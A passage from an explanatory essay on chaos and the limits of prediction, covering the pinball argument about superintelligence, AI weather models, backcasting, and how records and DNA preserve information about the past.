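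| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pinball | 5 to 6 times | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 20 to 22 |
| Bumper cars | 5 times | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 25 |
| Billiards | 70 times | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 |
| Water | 4.6 times | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.6 |
| Air | about 4,000 times | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | less than 1 |

Billiards becomes unpredictable sooner than bumper cars, mainly because a billiard ball travels much farther between collisions relative to its size. In air and water, quantum uncertainty matters before a molecule completes one collision.

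Heninger is right that there is a quantum limit, but he puts it in the wrong place. Twelve bounces may still be optimistic for a real machine, because heat makes the atoms in the ball and the disks vibrate, and no surface is perfectly smooth. An agent that solved these engineering problems would gain perhaps ten bounces.

Even a far lower limit would make little difference. Givental (2026), in *Indeterminism and classical mechanics*, simulated a ball on a square table, four metres wide, with a round obstacle in the middle. He then changed the obstacle's radius by 10⁻³⁵ metres, roughly the Planck length, below which many physicists expect the ordinary idea of distance to break down. The ball's path was visibly different by its 30th bounce off the obstacle. In Heninger's game, an error that small would grow larger than a disk after about 48 bounces.

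The effects of outside influences grow in the same way. Givental cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about a fluid modelled as hard spheres. After several dozen collisions, the spheres' motion depends on the gravitational pull of electrons at the edge of the visible universe. Predicting the motion beyond that point would require data about those electrons too.

Albrecht and Phillips argue that everyday randomness, such as that of a coin toss, is quantum in origin. They trace the roughly one-millisecond variation in the timing of nerve signals to the random motion of molecules in the water around nerve cells. If a hand moving at five metres per second throws a coin one centimetre wide, a millisecond's difference changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to decide between heads and tails. This estimate is rough and applies to a human hand. A machine that timed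 the throw to the nearest microsecond would reduce the uncertainty a thousandfold, and the toss might then be quite predictable.

### Averages, attractors and slow variables

Beyond the prediction horizon, an agent can still predict a chaotic system's statistics. If the fish pond follows the rule 4r(1 − r), nobody can predict the density in week 500 from an ordinary measurement today. But for almost every starting density, over a long period the density will be below a tenth of the maximum in about 20 per cent of weeks and above nine-tenths in another 20 per cent. In the pinball game, a player who cannot predict one ball's path can still calculate what fraction of a thousand randomly launched balls will survive five bounces.

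Many systems with friction also have an attractor, a set of states they settle into from many different starting points. A pendulum that a motor pushes back and forth may swing chaotically, making its angle an hour from now unpredictable, but it soon settles into the same range of angles and speeds however it started. An agent can rely on that range when designing a machine around the pendulum.

Coarse-graining means dropping fine detail and keeping only large-scale or slow variables, such as the pressure of a gas. Pressure hardly fluctuates because it is an average over so many molecular impacts.

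The solar system shows how large the gap between fast and slow variables can be. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar, 2023) puts the Lyapunov time of the inner planets' orbits at about five million years. By the horizon formula, an error of one metre in the Earth's position would grow to the distance between the Earth and the Sun in about 130 million years. Measuring the position to the nearest millimetre would delay this by only 35 million years. But Mercury's orbit has only about a one per cent chance of becoming stretched enough to cause a collision or eject a planet over the next five billion years, which is a thousand Lyapunov times.

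To find out why the orbits are so stable, Mogavero and colleagues calculated a Lyapunov exponent for each independent way that orbits can separate in a simplified model of the inner planets. The slowest separation had a timescale of about 500 million years, a hundred times longer than the usual figure. They also found combinations of orbital properties that are nearly constant because only weak gravitational effects change them. These combinations appear to keep the orbits within bounds while other details become unpredictable. *Diffusion as a Signature of Chaos* (2025) describes how the planets' orbits keep their shapes even after the planets' exact positions along them become unpredictable. *Numerical analysis of Lyapunov Times for Trans-Neptunian Objects and Main-Belt Asteroids* (2026) explains that astronomers use the term "stable chaos" for similar behavior in some asteroids, whose orbits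 hardly change over millions of years despite short Lyapunov times.

A short Lyapunov time, then, does not by itself make a system unpredictable in the ways that matter to a plan. But in some systems the averages can also change unpredictably over time, as Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. A system may also have several long-term patterns of behaviour, with tiny differences at the start determining which one it follows. Past averages can then be badly misleading. Heninger and Johnson accept that some patterns survive even in such systems, and that a superintelligence might find ones that humans have missed.

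### Whether unpredictability limits skill

Heninger argues from the pinball game that a player who doesn't know what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently, so chaos puts "a ceiling on your abilities". AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Almost anyone can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and in chess the best programs are far better than the best humans. In pinball, no player can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns. If many important tasks are like pinball, a superintelligence would have less of an advantage over humans than if they were like chess.

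The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that this confuses predicting a ball with playing well. Good players can keep a ball going for so long that their scores are limited by tiredness rather than chaos. Heninger himself explains that they catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. Catching the ball wipes out the accumulated error, because balls arriving along many different paths all come to rest in the same place. Heninger thinks this supports his view because the experts are avoiding the chaotic part of the table, while Gwern thinks it refutes that view because they get very high scores anyway.

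A player can also stay in the chaotic part and correct the ball as it goes. Suppose the player could nudge Heninger's ball after every bounce, leaving an error of a hundredth of a millimetre each time. The next bounce would increase the error to a twentieth of a millimetre before the player corrected it again, so the ball would stay on course for a million bounces. If the player could act only after every fourth bounce, the error would reach about 6 millimetres before each correction, which is probably still manageable. After five bounces it would be 31 millimetres, and the ball might already have missed a disk.

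With feedback, the prediction horizon only has to be longer than the gap between corrections. The player needs little fresh information. If an error grows fivefold with each bounce, a theorem in control theory puts the minimum at log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per bounce. Gwern argues more generally that speed, accurate prediction and the power to intervene can substitute for one another. In experimental fusion reactors, fast control systems adjust magnetic fields to keep a hot, turbulent plasma in place, although nobody can predict the plasma's motion in detail for long. Some systems can be kept stable without any measurement. For example, a rigid pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

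Gwern also points out that an agent doesn't have to play the game as given. Someone who only wanted a high score could get one without predicting any bounces, by moving the ball with a magnet, opening the machine and changing its settings, or paying an expert to play.

The error growth rate behind the figure of 12 bounces determines how often and how accurately a player must intervene, so it helps show which tasks are feasible. But it cannot establish a ceiling on skill without further facts about what the player can see and do. Gwern goes too far in dismissing the figure as irrelevant on the grounds that any other number would have supported Heninger's conclusion equally well.

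Another objection to Heninger's argument is that humans build cities and fly to the Moon despite living among chaotic systems they cannot predict. If chaos left little room for intelligence, it should have stopped them too. To show that a superintelligence could do little better than humans, one would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and that there is no way to avoid or control the remaining chaos. Heninger and Johnson do not show this, and they say that many tasks leave plenty of room to improve on human performance. Their narrower claim, that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in predicting a chaotic system, does follow from the horizon formula.

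### When feedback is slow or absent

The original argument is much stronger when the agent can act only once. If the player launches the ball and then can't touch it again, the limit of roughly 20 bounces applies in full, however intelligent the player is. A similar limit applies to any plan that relies on one small action to produce a particular result through a long chain of chaotic events.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) argues that an agent can control a chaotic system only if it can make the same sort of change as the disturbances do, and faster than the Lyapunov time. This may be impossible if the disturbances are the motions of individual molecules deep inside the system. The page applies this condition to human brains, where it is unclear how much molecular noise affects behaviour through chaos.

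A reader commenting on a copy of *superintelligence is not omniscience* suggested calling chaotic systems "steerable systems", because a very weak push can have a large effect later. In the pinball game, a push that moves the ball by the width of an atom changes its position 12 bounces later by more than two centimetres. But to choose the right push, an agent has to know the ball's path to better than the width of an atom. Otherwise the error in its measurements affects the result at least as much as the push does, and the result still depends on luck. So the agent can use a weaker push only if it has better measurements, and to plan one more bounce ahead, it needs both the push and the measurements to be five times finer.

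Another commenter replied that steering a chaotic system works only while it continues, because the system soon drifts from the intended path once the agent loses contact. Other agents can also counteract the steering. Someone beside the table who corrects the ball after every bounce can cancel the effect of a much more intelligent player who acted 12 bounces earlier.

*Applications of Chaos* (Aceso Under Glass, 2024) suggests that engineers can use the limits chaos puts on prediction to reject a design before spending money on it. If even the idealised equations for a device are chaotic, the real device is unlikely to be easier to predict. A superintelligence could likewise discard plans that depend on long, uncorrected forecasts and look for ones with frequent feedback.

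Givental notes that in a system without friction, errors grow at the same typical rate in both directions of time. An agent that sees the pinball after its 30th bounce and calculates backwards will therefore lose track of it after about 20 bounces, as it would going forwards. Feedback cannot help with the past, because the agent cannot nudge the ball back onto the right path after the bounces have happened. It could recover the earlier part of the path only from other evidence, such as a film of the game or marks on the disks.

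## Weather prediction as a test, forward and backward in time

Weather is the best-measured case of a claimed limit on prediction, because forecasters have checked their forecasts against the weather every day for decades. For most of that time, meteorologists have generally believed that detailed forecasts cannot be useful more than about two weeks ahead. Recent experiments with AI weather models challenge that figure, and some of these models can also estimate past weather from present weather.

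### Where the two-week figure came from

The two-week figure comes from a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues on whether a global observing system was feasible. They ran early computer models of the atmosphere from slightly different starting conditions and compared the results. In the model they considered most realistic, the difference between two runs doubled about every five days. From this they estimated that weather could be predicted at most about two weeks ahead in winter and somewhat further ahead in summer.

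Shen, Pielke and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, call the two-week limit a reasonable extrapolation from the models of the 1960s, but not fundamental physics. Other models of the time gave different answers. In one, errors grew slowly for 30 days and then began to double every six or seven days. In a model at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, errors seemed to reach their maximum after about three weeks, according to UCAR's *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*.

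An error that doubles every five days grows sevenfold in two weeks. The estimate therefore fits a starting error about one-seventh as large as the difference between two unrelated weather maps for the same season. By the horizon formula, halving that error would add five days to the forecast, and each further halving would add five more. If weather errors grew this way, better instruments could keep extending the limit.

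### How small errors spread to large weather systems

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested that better instruments would eventually stop extending the range of weather forecasts. *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* proposes that in some fluids, errors grow to full size within a fixed time, however small they are at the start. The physicist Tim Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024). It differs from the chaos of the pinball game, where a smaller starting error always makes longer predictions possible.

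Small motions in the atmosphere change faster than large ones. A gust lasts seconds, a thunderstorm an hour or so, and a large storm system several days. A forecast's error in one gust soon spreads to a whole cloud, and later to the weather over a region. Measuring the gusts would delay this spread only briefly, because its first steps are the fastest.

*Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a presentation at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives the calculation. Let k be the wavenumber, which is larger for smaller features, and E(k) the wind's kinetic energy at that wavenumber. The time an error takes to spread from features of one size to features twice as large is roughly

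t(k) = k^(−3/2) E(k)^(−1/2)

In the atmosphere, E(k) is proportional to k^(−5/3) for features smaller than about 400 kilometres, which makes t(k) proportional to k^(−2/3). Each step then takes 63 per cent as long as the next larger one. If the last step takes a time t₁, all the steps together take

t₁ (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7 t₁

even if the error starts in infinitely small features. If E(k) fell as k^(−3) or faster at all sizes, the steps would not get shorter, the sum would have no limit, and better data would always help.

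*Thunderstorms Do Not Get Butterflies* (Durran and Weyn, 2016) gives figures from an updated version of Lorenz's model. If the only initial errors are in features 38 metres across, the forecast is useless for everything up to a kilometre across after 20 minutes, and up to 100 kilometres after about nine hours. Measuring the wind down to 38 metres instead of a kilometre therefore extends the useful forecast by only about 20 minutes. By the formula above, perfect data about everything smaller than 38 metres would add two or three minutes more.

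Durran and Weyn then put an error with the same energy into the largest features in the model. Within three hours it had degraded the forecast almost as much as the first error had, although it was equivalent to misjudging a wind of ten metres per second by only a third of a millimetre per second. No observing system comes near that accuracy. They conclude that butterflies will never matter in practice, because errors in the large-scale winds will always spoil the forecast first.

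The real butterfly effect is also not a proved limit. In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) called it an open question whether the standard equations of fluid flow have this property, though they found evidence of something like it in simulations and real forecasts. In real air, viscosity smooths out the smallest motions, so the series above stops at features about a millimetre across. Ordinary chaos applies below that size, but errors there grow so fast that each tenfold gain in precision would extend the forecast by only seconds.

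The effect also depends on the weather. In simulations from *Intrinsic versus Practical Limits of Atmospheric Predictability* (Sun and Zhang, 2016), forecasts of dry air kept improving as the starting error shrank. When the air was moist enough for strong storms, each further reduction in the error improved the forecast less.

### Estimates since the 1960s

Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend forecasts by at most five days, to about 15 days outside the tropics. A tenfold cut is about 3.3 halvings, so each halving adds at most about 1.5 days, compared with five in the 1966 estimate. The meteorologists Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the method, and members of the original group answered them in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020).

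*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) lists several longer estimates. In simulations that assume a perfect model, errors level off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts with slightly different initial conditions extends forecast skill to about 23 days.

Slow, large-scale patterns can be predictable much further ahead than day-to-day weather. ECMWF's *Living with the butterfly effect* reports that by 2013 its forecasts could predict the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of cloud and rain that moves east through the tropics, about 27 days ahead. They could predict the monthly average sea temperatures linked to El Niño several months ahead. Both results are compatible with a two-week limit on forecasting each day's temperature and chance of rain.

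### What AI weather models have achieved

An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere at one time and estimates its state a few hours or a day later. Feeding each result back into the network produces a longer forecast. Most of these models are trained on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF makes by combining observations with a physics-based model.

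Leading weather centres have started to use AI models in their daily work. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures and need far less computing. In their tests on dates in 2020 and 2021, the AI model Pangu-Weather made skilful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead. By the usual definition, a forecast is skilful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal stays above 0.6.

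*Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models do well for up to 15 days but often become unstable in longer runs. Of eight leading models run for a simulated year, some broke down completely, stopped reproducing the seasons, or developed too much energy in small-scale motions.

AI has already overturned one supposed limit on weather forecasting. A 1994 estimate implied that forecasting from past weather alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records. That figure applied to a method that searches for a past day almost identical to today and copies what happened next. Neural networks can learn how weather patterns develop without finding such a day, partly because they can apply what happened in one region to another. The estimate therefore gave little indication of how much a better method could learn from the records.

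### Starting conditions chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested whether better starting conditions could have kept forecasts accurate much further ahead. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and 732 start times, two for each day of 2020. For each start time, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error, repeating the process hundreds of times. The average squared error at ten days fell by 86 per cent, and every start improved by at least 77 per cent.

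For 61 of the start times, they fitted the starting conditions to up to 32 days of later weather. The resulting forecasts stayed above the usual skill threshold for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill for 33.

The changes were about as large as the errors in ordinary weather data, typically a third of a degree for the temperature about 1.5 kilometres up. So some starting conditions close to the ones forecasters already use lead to good month-long forecasts in GraphCast. But a vast number of others nearby lead to bad forecasts, and Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to tell them apart. Adding the average change to every starting condition reduced the forecast error by only 1 to 2 per cent.

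The fish pond shows why hindsight helps so much. Under the rule 4r(1 − r), a forecaster loses one bit of information about the density each week. Someone looking back gains one bit about the starting density from each later week by learning whether that week's density was above or below half the maximum. After 20 weeks, these crude observations fix the starting density to five or six decimal places. Crude observations from before the starting week could not replace them, because any error in them would have grown by the time the forecast began.

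The optimised starting conditions also have to be very precise. Vonich and Hakim found that 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, were too coarse for fitting much more than 14 days of weather, so they used 64-bit numbers for the longer forecasts. Seven digits can record an air temperature to within a few hundred-thousandths of a degree, which is far more precise than any weather station can measure.

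It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from correcting the weather data and how much from compensating for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the average improvement peaked at 21 per cent after four days, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast at that point, and some forecasts got worse. Part of the gap arose because Pangu-Weather cannot use all the information in GraphCast's starting conditions, but the result still suggests that many of the changes helped only GraphCast.

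Vonich and Hakim argue that GraphCast could not have followed the real weather for a month unless the large-scale atmosphere were predictable at least that far ahead. A sceptic could reply that tiny changes to the starting values can steer a chaotic model towards almost any target, even if the model is wrong. The adjustable starting values number only 1.6 per cent of the values the longest forecasts had to match, which leaves less room for such steering. But weather at neighbouring places and times is very similar, so the forecasts had far fewer independent values to match than that percentage suggests. Testing the same starting values in several physics-based models would help settle the question.

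### Why AI models miss the butterfly effect

Very small errors grow much more slowly in AI weather models than in detailed physics-based models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to coarse-grained training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested the idea on the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well, but small errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. Networks trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the fast error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

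Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With only the one-hour version, the forecast stayed skilful for 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version, and tiny errors grew much faster. They suggest that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of thunderstorms on larger weather systems without tracking each storm.

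Less detailed training data can give better forecasts because real networks have to learn which details to ignore, and coarse data leave out many of them. An ideal reasoner would never do worse with more data, because it could ignore any details that did not help.

Other causes may have contributed to the size of the drop. The one-hour version takes 24 steps for each step of the 24-hour version, so its own errors have more chances to build up. It also produced unrealistic small-scale motions. In the Lorenz 96 test, the network trained on every variable was less accurate even over a single short step. Hassanzadeh and colleagues present coarse-graining as a hypothesis that their experiments support and do not claim that the one-hour version shows the real butterfly effect.

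### Estimating past weather

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to "backcast", or estimate the weather a day earlier. They used the same design and ERA5 data as a forecasting network, but swapped the input and output. The backcasts stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the forecasts.

This is surprising because a normal weather simulation fails quickly if it runs backwards. Heat flow is a simple example. A ripple in temperature with wavenumber k fades in proportion to e^(−κk²t), where κ measures how easily heat spreads, so a ripple half as wide fades four times as fast. In a backward calculation, ripples grow at the same rates, so even a tiny error in the narrowest ripples soon overwhelms everything else. In Lorenz's 1963 three-variable weather model, errors grow 16 times faster backwards than forwards.

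The backcasting network avoids this by estimating which earlier large-scale pattern best fits today's map, instead of running the equations of the weather in reverse. It bases the estimate on decades of real weather, from which it has learned which patterns tend to come before others. Someone who sees a half-melted ice cube can likewise infer that it was bigger five minutes ago without refreezing any of the water. Both the atmosphere and the computer keep producing entropy while the network runs. The network does not recover the atmosphere's earlier microstate, or even its individual gusts.

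Coarse-graining also makes the task easier because it removes many of the small motions where friction and mixing are strongest. The large-scale patterns that remain are closer to reversible. They are still partly irreversible, which would explain why backcasts lose skill sooner than forecasts. If so, the gap should be widest where irreversible processes are strongest. In the ERA5 tests, it was widest in the tropics, where rising moist air and heavy rain produce a lot of entropy.

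### Which part of the limit has moved

There are stronger reasons to expect some limit than to put it at two weeks. Most later estimates for large-scale weather are longer, and Vonich and Hakim's result makes a month conceivable. But their forecasts used information that nobody has on the starting day, and AI forecasts made without it still lose skill after nine or ten days in the tests above. A superintelligence might gain some time by correcting faults in today's models and combining observations better. It would need better observations to go much further, and if the real butterfly effect exists, each improvement would add less time than the one before. It still couldn't predict individual thunderstorms more than a few hours ahead unless it knew the large-scale winds and temperatures around them far more accurately than we do now.

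Looking up past weather in records is easier than backcasting it. A newspaper from a particular day last month will usually report that day's weather, even though today's weather map may reveal little about it.

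## What the present records about the past

We can look up last month's weather because somebody measured it and wrote the result down. Laplace's intellect would not need such records, because the microscopic laws work in both directions of time and it could calculate the past from the exact microstate. A real agent knows only the macrostate, and calculating backwards from a macrostate produces errors that calculating forwards does not.

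### Why statistics alone gets the past wrong

Suppose 100 numbered balls lie in two boxes. At each move, someone picks a number at random and moves that ball to the other box. If the left box holds 70 balls now, the next move will probably take one out of it, so the expected number falls to 69.6. After 100 moves, the expected number is about 53. The split tends to even out because there are far more ways to divide the balls nearly evenly than very unevenly. Ludwig Boltzmann explained the rise of entropy in the same way.

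The same calculation applies to the past. If an agent knows only today's count and otherwise treats all arrangements of the balls as equally likely, every move is as probable as its reverse. The expected number in the left box 100 moves ago is then about 53, which would make today's 70 a chance peak between two more even periods. *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024) traces this "reversibility objection" to Josef Loschmidt, who raised it against Boltzmann in the 1870s.

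A half-melted block of ice on a warm floor will be more melted in five minutes. Calculating backward implies that it was probably also more melted five minutes ago, and that a puddle has since frozen by itself. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) points out that, by the same reasoning, all our memories and records of the past are probably wrong. A newspaper with yesterday's date would more likely be a chance arrangement of fibre and ink than the product of a printing press.

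### The past hypothesis

The usual remedy is to assume that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy. The philosopher David Albert named this the past hypothesis in 2000, though *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) finds the idea in work by Boltzmann from 1896 and Richard Feynman from 1965. An agent that accepts it rules out every history that starts in any other state. In the example of the boxes, suppose all 100 balls were on the left 46 moves ago. The agent should then expect a count of about 70 today, and the earlier counts were probably higher.

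The assumption works only if the start was recent enough. If all the balls were on the left 1,000 moves ago, they would have evened out by now. Today's 70 on the left would again be a chance fluctuation, with about 53 on the left 100 moves earlier. *Closed Quantum Boltzmann Bridges* (2026) describes the same effect in a model gas with a known start and a known present, where the expected entropy can rise above its present value and then fall back to it. The past hypothesis therefore supports ordinary beliefs about yesterday only because the universe is still far from equilibrium, with stars that have not burned out.

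Physicists and philosophers disagree about what kind of assumption the low-entropy past is. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) suggests that it may be a law of nature that selects some of the histories allowed by the laws of motion. Rovelli (2014), in *Why do we remember the past and not the future?*, suggests that the past has low entropy relative to the large-scale variables through which we interact with the world, and that its microstate need not have been special. *Time arrow without past hypothesis* (2023) proves that in a toy model, an arrow of time can emerge from typical starting states without this assumption. It is not known whether the real universe works that way.

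The case for a low-entropy past is also circular, because the evidence for it comes from records, and the usual reason for trusting records depends on entropy having been lower in the past. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law*, compare this with the argument that each of us is probably a "Boltzmann brain", a brain that came together by chance complete with false memories. That argument is circular too, because it relies on laws of physics that people learned from records of past experiments. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot work out from the statistics of entropy which moments to take as given, and they do not argue for either side. A superintelligence would also have to start from some such assumption. It could then learn a great deal about the past from records, limited in practice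 by how much the surviving records contain.

### How a record works

A record is a present feature that is strongly correlated with a particular past event. Hartle (1997), in *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History*, defines records more broadly to include records of the future, such as a table of coming eclipses. He argues that records of the past are far more common because of the second law of thermodynamics. A crater on the Moon, a track left in mica by a splitting atom and the ink on a page all formed in processes that raised entropy, so they can only be records of earlier events. Hartle adds that in quantum mechanics, working out the past generally requires some knowledge of the initial state of the universe, even if the present state is completely known.

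*Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law* (Wolpert and Kipper, 2024) explains why a photograph is much more useful than a backward calculation. Before exposure, the film is in a known blank state. Anyone who compares the exposed film with that state can infer what light reached it, without knowing what has happened in the room since, as long as the image has stayed stable. To calculate yesterday's scene from the room as it is today, an agent would need to know about everything that had interacted with the room since then.

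This still leaves the question of how anyone knows the film was blank. A second record could show this, but then someone would have to know that record's earlier state too. Albert and the philosopher Barry Loewer end the regress with the past hypothesis, which makes suitable blank states likely. Wolpert and Kipper think this account is incomplete, because it relies on entropy rising in the things we know about. The entropy of the weather stays roughly constant, yet we know far more about the weather five weeks ago than five weeks from now.

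Their own explanation depends on how the blank state comes about. The tide leaves a beach smooth whatever marks were on it before. Many possible earlier states of the sand have become one, so by Landauer's principle the information that distinguished them must have gone into the surroundings as entropy. Under the second law, this erasure happens only toward the future, so the smooth beach came before the footprints. Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, reach a similar conclusion even for memories that produce no entropy. But *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) argues that the second law alone is not enough to explain the direction of memory.

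### How much a later state reveals

Rupprecht and Vural (2018), in *Limits on Inferring the Past*, measure what an agent still does not know about an earlier state after it has seen a later one. They call this the retrodiction entropy. If X₀ is the earlier state and Xₜ the state after a time t, its average value is

H(X₀) − I(X₀;Xₜ)

After an agent observes the present state, its remaining uncertainty about the past state equals its initial uncertainty minus the mutual information between the two states. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so the formula also links retrodiction to prediction. In a system at equilibrium, the past is exactly as hard to infer as the future. If the system started with less entropy than it has at equilibrium, the past is easier to infer because the agent was less uncertain about it to begin with.

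How fast the information disappears depends on the forces involved. Rupprecht and Vural imagine N particles that start together at an unknown point before heat jostles them. The agent sees where they end up and estimates where they began. The table gives the typical error of this estimate along one direction, assuming the agent had no prior information about the starting point. D measures the strength of the jostling, and k measures how strongly the slope pushes the particles.

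| Surface | Typical error after time t |
| --- | --- |
| Flat | √(2Dt/N) |
| Bowl | √(D(e^(2kt) − 1)/(kN)) |
| Hilltop | √(D(1 − e^(−2kt))/(kN)) |

On a flat surface the error grows slowly, and using four times as many particles halves it. In a bowl the error soon grows exponentially, because particles from every starting point collect at the bottom. On a hilltop it levels off and never exceeds √(D/(kN)). The slope magnifies both the original distance from the summit and the effects of early jostling, so later jostling is too small by comparison to hide where the particles started. By t = 5/k, the error in the bowl is about 150 times the error on the hilltop.

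The hilltop's instability makes the particles' future hard to predict but preserves information about their past. In the pinball game, the past is hard to reconstruct too, because without friction, errors grow whether the motion is calculated forward or backward in time.

Rupprecht and Vural found something similar in the rule for the fish pond. They replaced the 4 in 4r(1 − r) with an adjustable growth factor. When the factor is between 1 and 3, almost every starting density leads to the same steady value, so the density in week 500 reveals nothing about the start. Just above 3, the density ends up alternating between two values. Half of the possible starting densities lead to one value in week 500 and half to the other, so the density that week reveals one bit about the start. As the factor rises, the cycle doubles to four values, then eight, and each doubling adds another bit.

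The doublings come closer together until chaos begins at a factor of about 3.57, where a later density contains the most information about the starting one. Above this point the information falls again in similar steps, and above about 3.68 almost none is left, except at some values where the pond returns to a regular cycle. The surprising result therefore applies to the onset of chaos, while strong chaos destroys information about the start as thoroughly as a steady state does.

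The pond also shows that the past may be unrecoverable even when the rule is deterministic. Densities of r and 1 − r in one week produce the same density the next week. Even an agent that knew today's density exactly would be left with two possible densities for last week and, with a factor of 4, about a million for 20 weeks ago.

### Many weak copies

Suppose a stored bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping at each step, much as each of Laplace's witnesses might reverse a report. After n steps, the probability that it matches its original value is

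½(1 + 0.98ⁿ)

After 100 steps this is 56.6 per cent, and the bit carries only about 0.013 bits of information about its original value.

Suppose there were 500 copies at the start, each flipping independently of the others. After 100 steps, about 283 of them should still be right, give or take 11, and a majority vote recovers the original 99.86 per cent of the time. Matching that reliability after 200 steps would take about 28,000 copies, and after 300 steps about 1.6 million. The number of copies needed grows exponentially because the information in each copy falls exponentially.

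The copies also have to be independent from the beginning. If there is only one copy for the first 50 steps, and someone then makes 500 from it, a vote at step 100 recovers the value at step 50 almost perfectly. But that value matches the original only 68 per cent of the time, and by the data-processing inequality no analysis of the 500 copies can do better. Hartle gives the example of the many texts that date the first Roman invasion of Britain to 55 BC. If they all took the date from Caesar's account, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that account.

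### Inferring the traits of ancestors

Living species similarly carry information about their ancestors. *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (Sober and Steel, 2013) applies a theorem about systems that change at random with fixed probabilities. If such a system can get from any state to any other and does not simply cycle, the mutual information between its past and present falls exponentially towards zero as the time between them grows. A single line of descent therefore carries less information about more distant ancestors.

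When lineages split, they create more copies of the information, which works against this loss. For a trait with two states that is equally likely to change in either direction, mathematicians have worked out exactly how much splitting is enough. With a 1 per cent chance of flipping at each step, if every lineage splits in two every 17 steps and none dies out, the descendants always retain some information about the first ancestor. If they split every 18 steps, the information eventually disappears. Sober and Steel note that a remote ancestor with a hundred living descendants may be easier to reconstruct than a more recent one with two.

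How much a trait reveals about a population's past also depends on why it spread. Suppose every member of a population now has trait A, and no mutations have occurred. If A spread purely by chance, its probability of taking over equalled its original share of the population. Today's result is then 20 times as probable if everyone had A at some earlier time as if only 5 per cent did, no matter how long ago that was. If A spread because it was useful, it could have taken over from almost any starting share, so its presence today is weaker evidence of how common it once was. Charles Darwin similarly argued that the fins of whales and fish are weak evidence that the two are closely related, because fins are useful for swimming.

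Selection can also preserve information. If it favours whichever trait is more common, the original majority tends to win, so the outcome reveals more about the past than it would under chance alone. If it favours the rarer trait, the outcome reveals less. The first case resembles the particle on the hilltop, and the second resembles the particle in the bowl.

Fossils can fill some of the gaps, but Sober and Steel point out that a fossil may come from a relative of today's species rather than an ancestor. Most fossils preserve only hard parts, and the fossils themselves decay.

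### Ancient DNA, RNA and proteins

A large animal dies with trillions of nearly identical copies of its DNA, which chemical reactions then break into pieces. If one in a hundred of the links between letters has broken, a stretch of 50 letters has a 60 per cent chance of being intact, and a stretch of 1,000 letters has about a 0.004 per cent chance. Geneticists therefore collect many short fragments and work out where they belong by comparing them with each other and with the DNA of living relatives. More fragments do not help once all of them are too short to place.

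The oldest confirmed DNA, from frozen sediment in Greenland, is about two million years old, according to ZME Science. RNA, which cells make when they use their genes, is usually more fragile, but Stockholm University's *The world's oldest RNA extracted from woolly mammoth* (2025) reports RNA sequences from a mammoth that had lain in Siberian permafrost for nearly 40,000 years. The previous record, from a wolf puppy, was about 14,000 years, according to The Scientist's *39,000-Year-Old Mammoth RNA Is the Oldest Ever Found and Sequenced*. RNA can also reveal things that DNA cannot, such as the signs of stress in this mammoth's muscles that may date from its last moments, described in Science News' *40,000-year-old woolly mammoth RNA offers a peek into its last moments*.

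Proteins last much longer than DNA but contain less detail. The oldest recovered are 21 to 24 million years old, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists recover ancient proteins from animal teeth*, and come from the tooth of a rhinoceros relative found in the Canadian Arctic. Researchers recovered more than 1,000 fragments of seven enamel proteins from the tooth (Science Chronicle, 2025).

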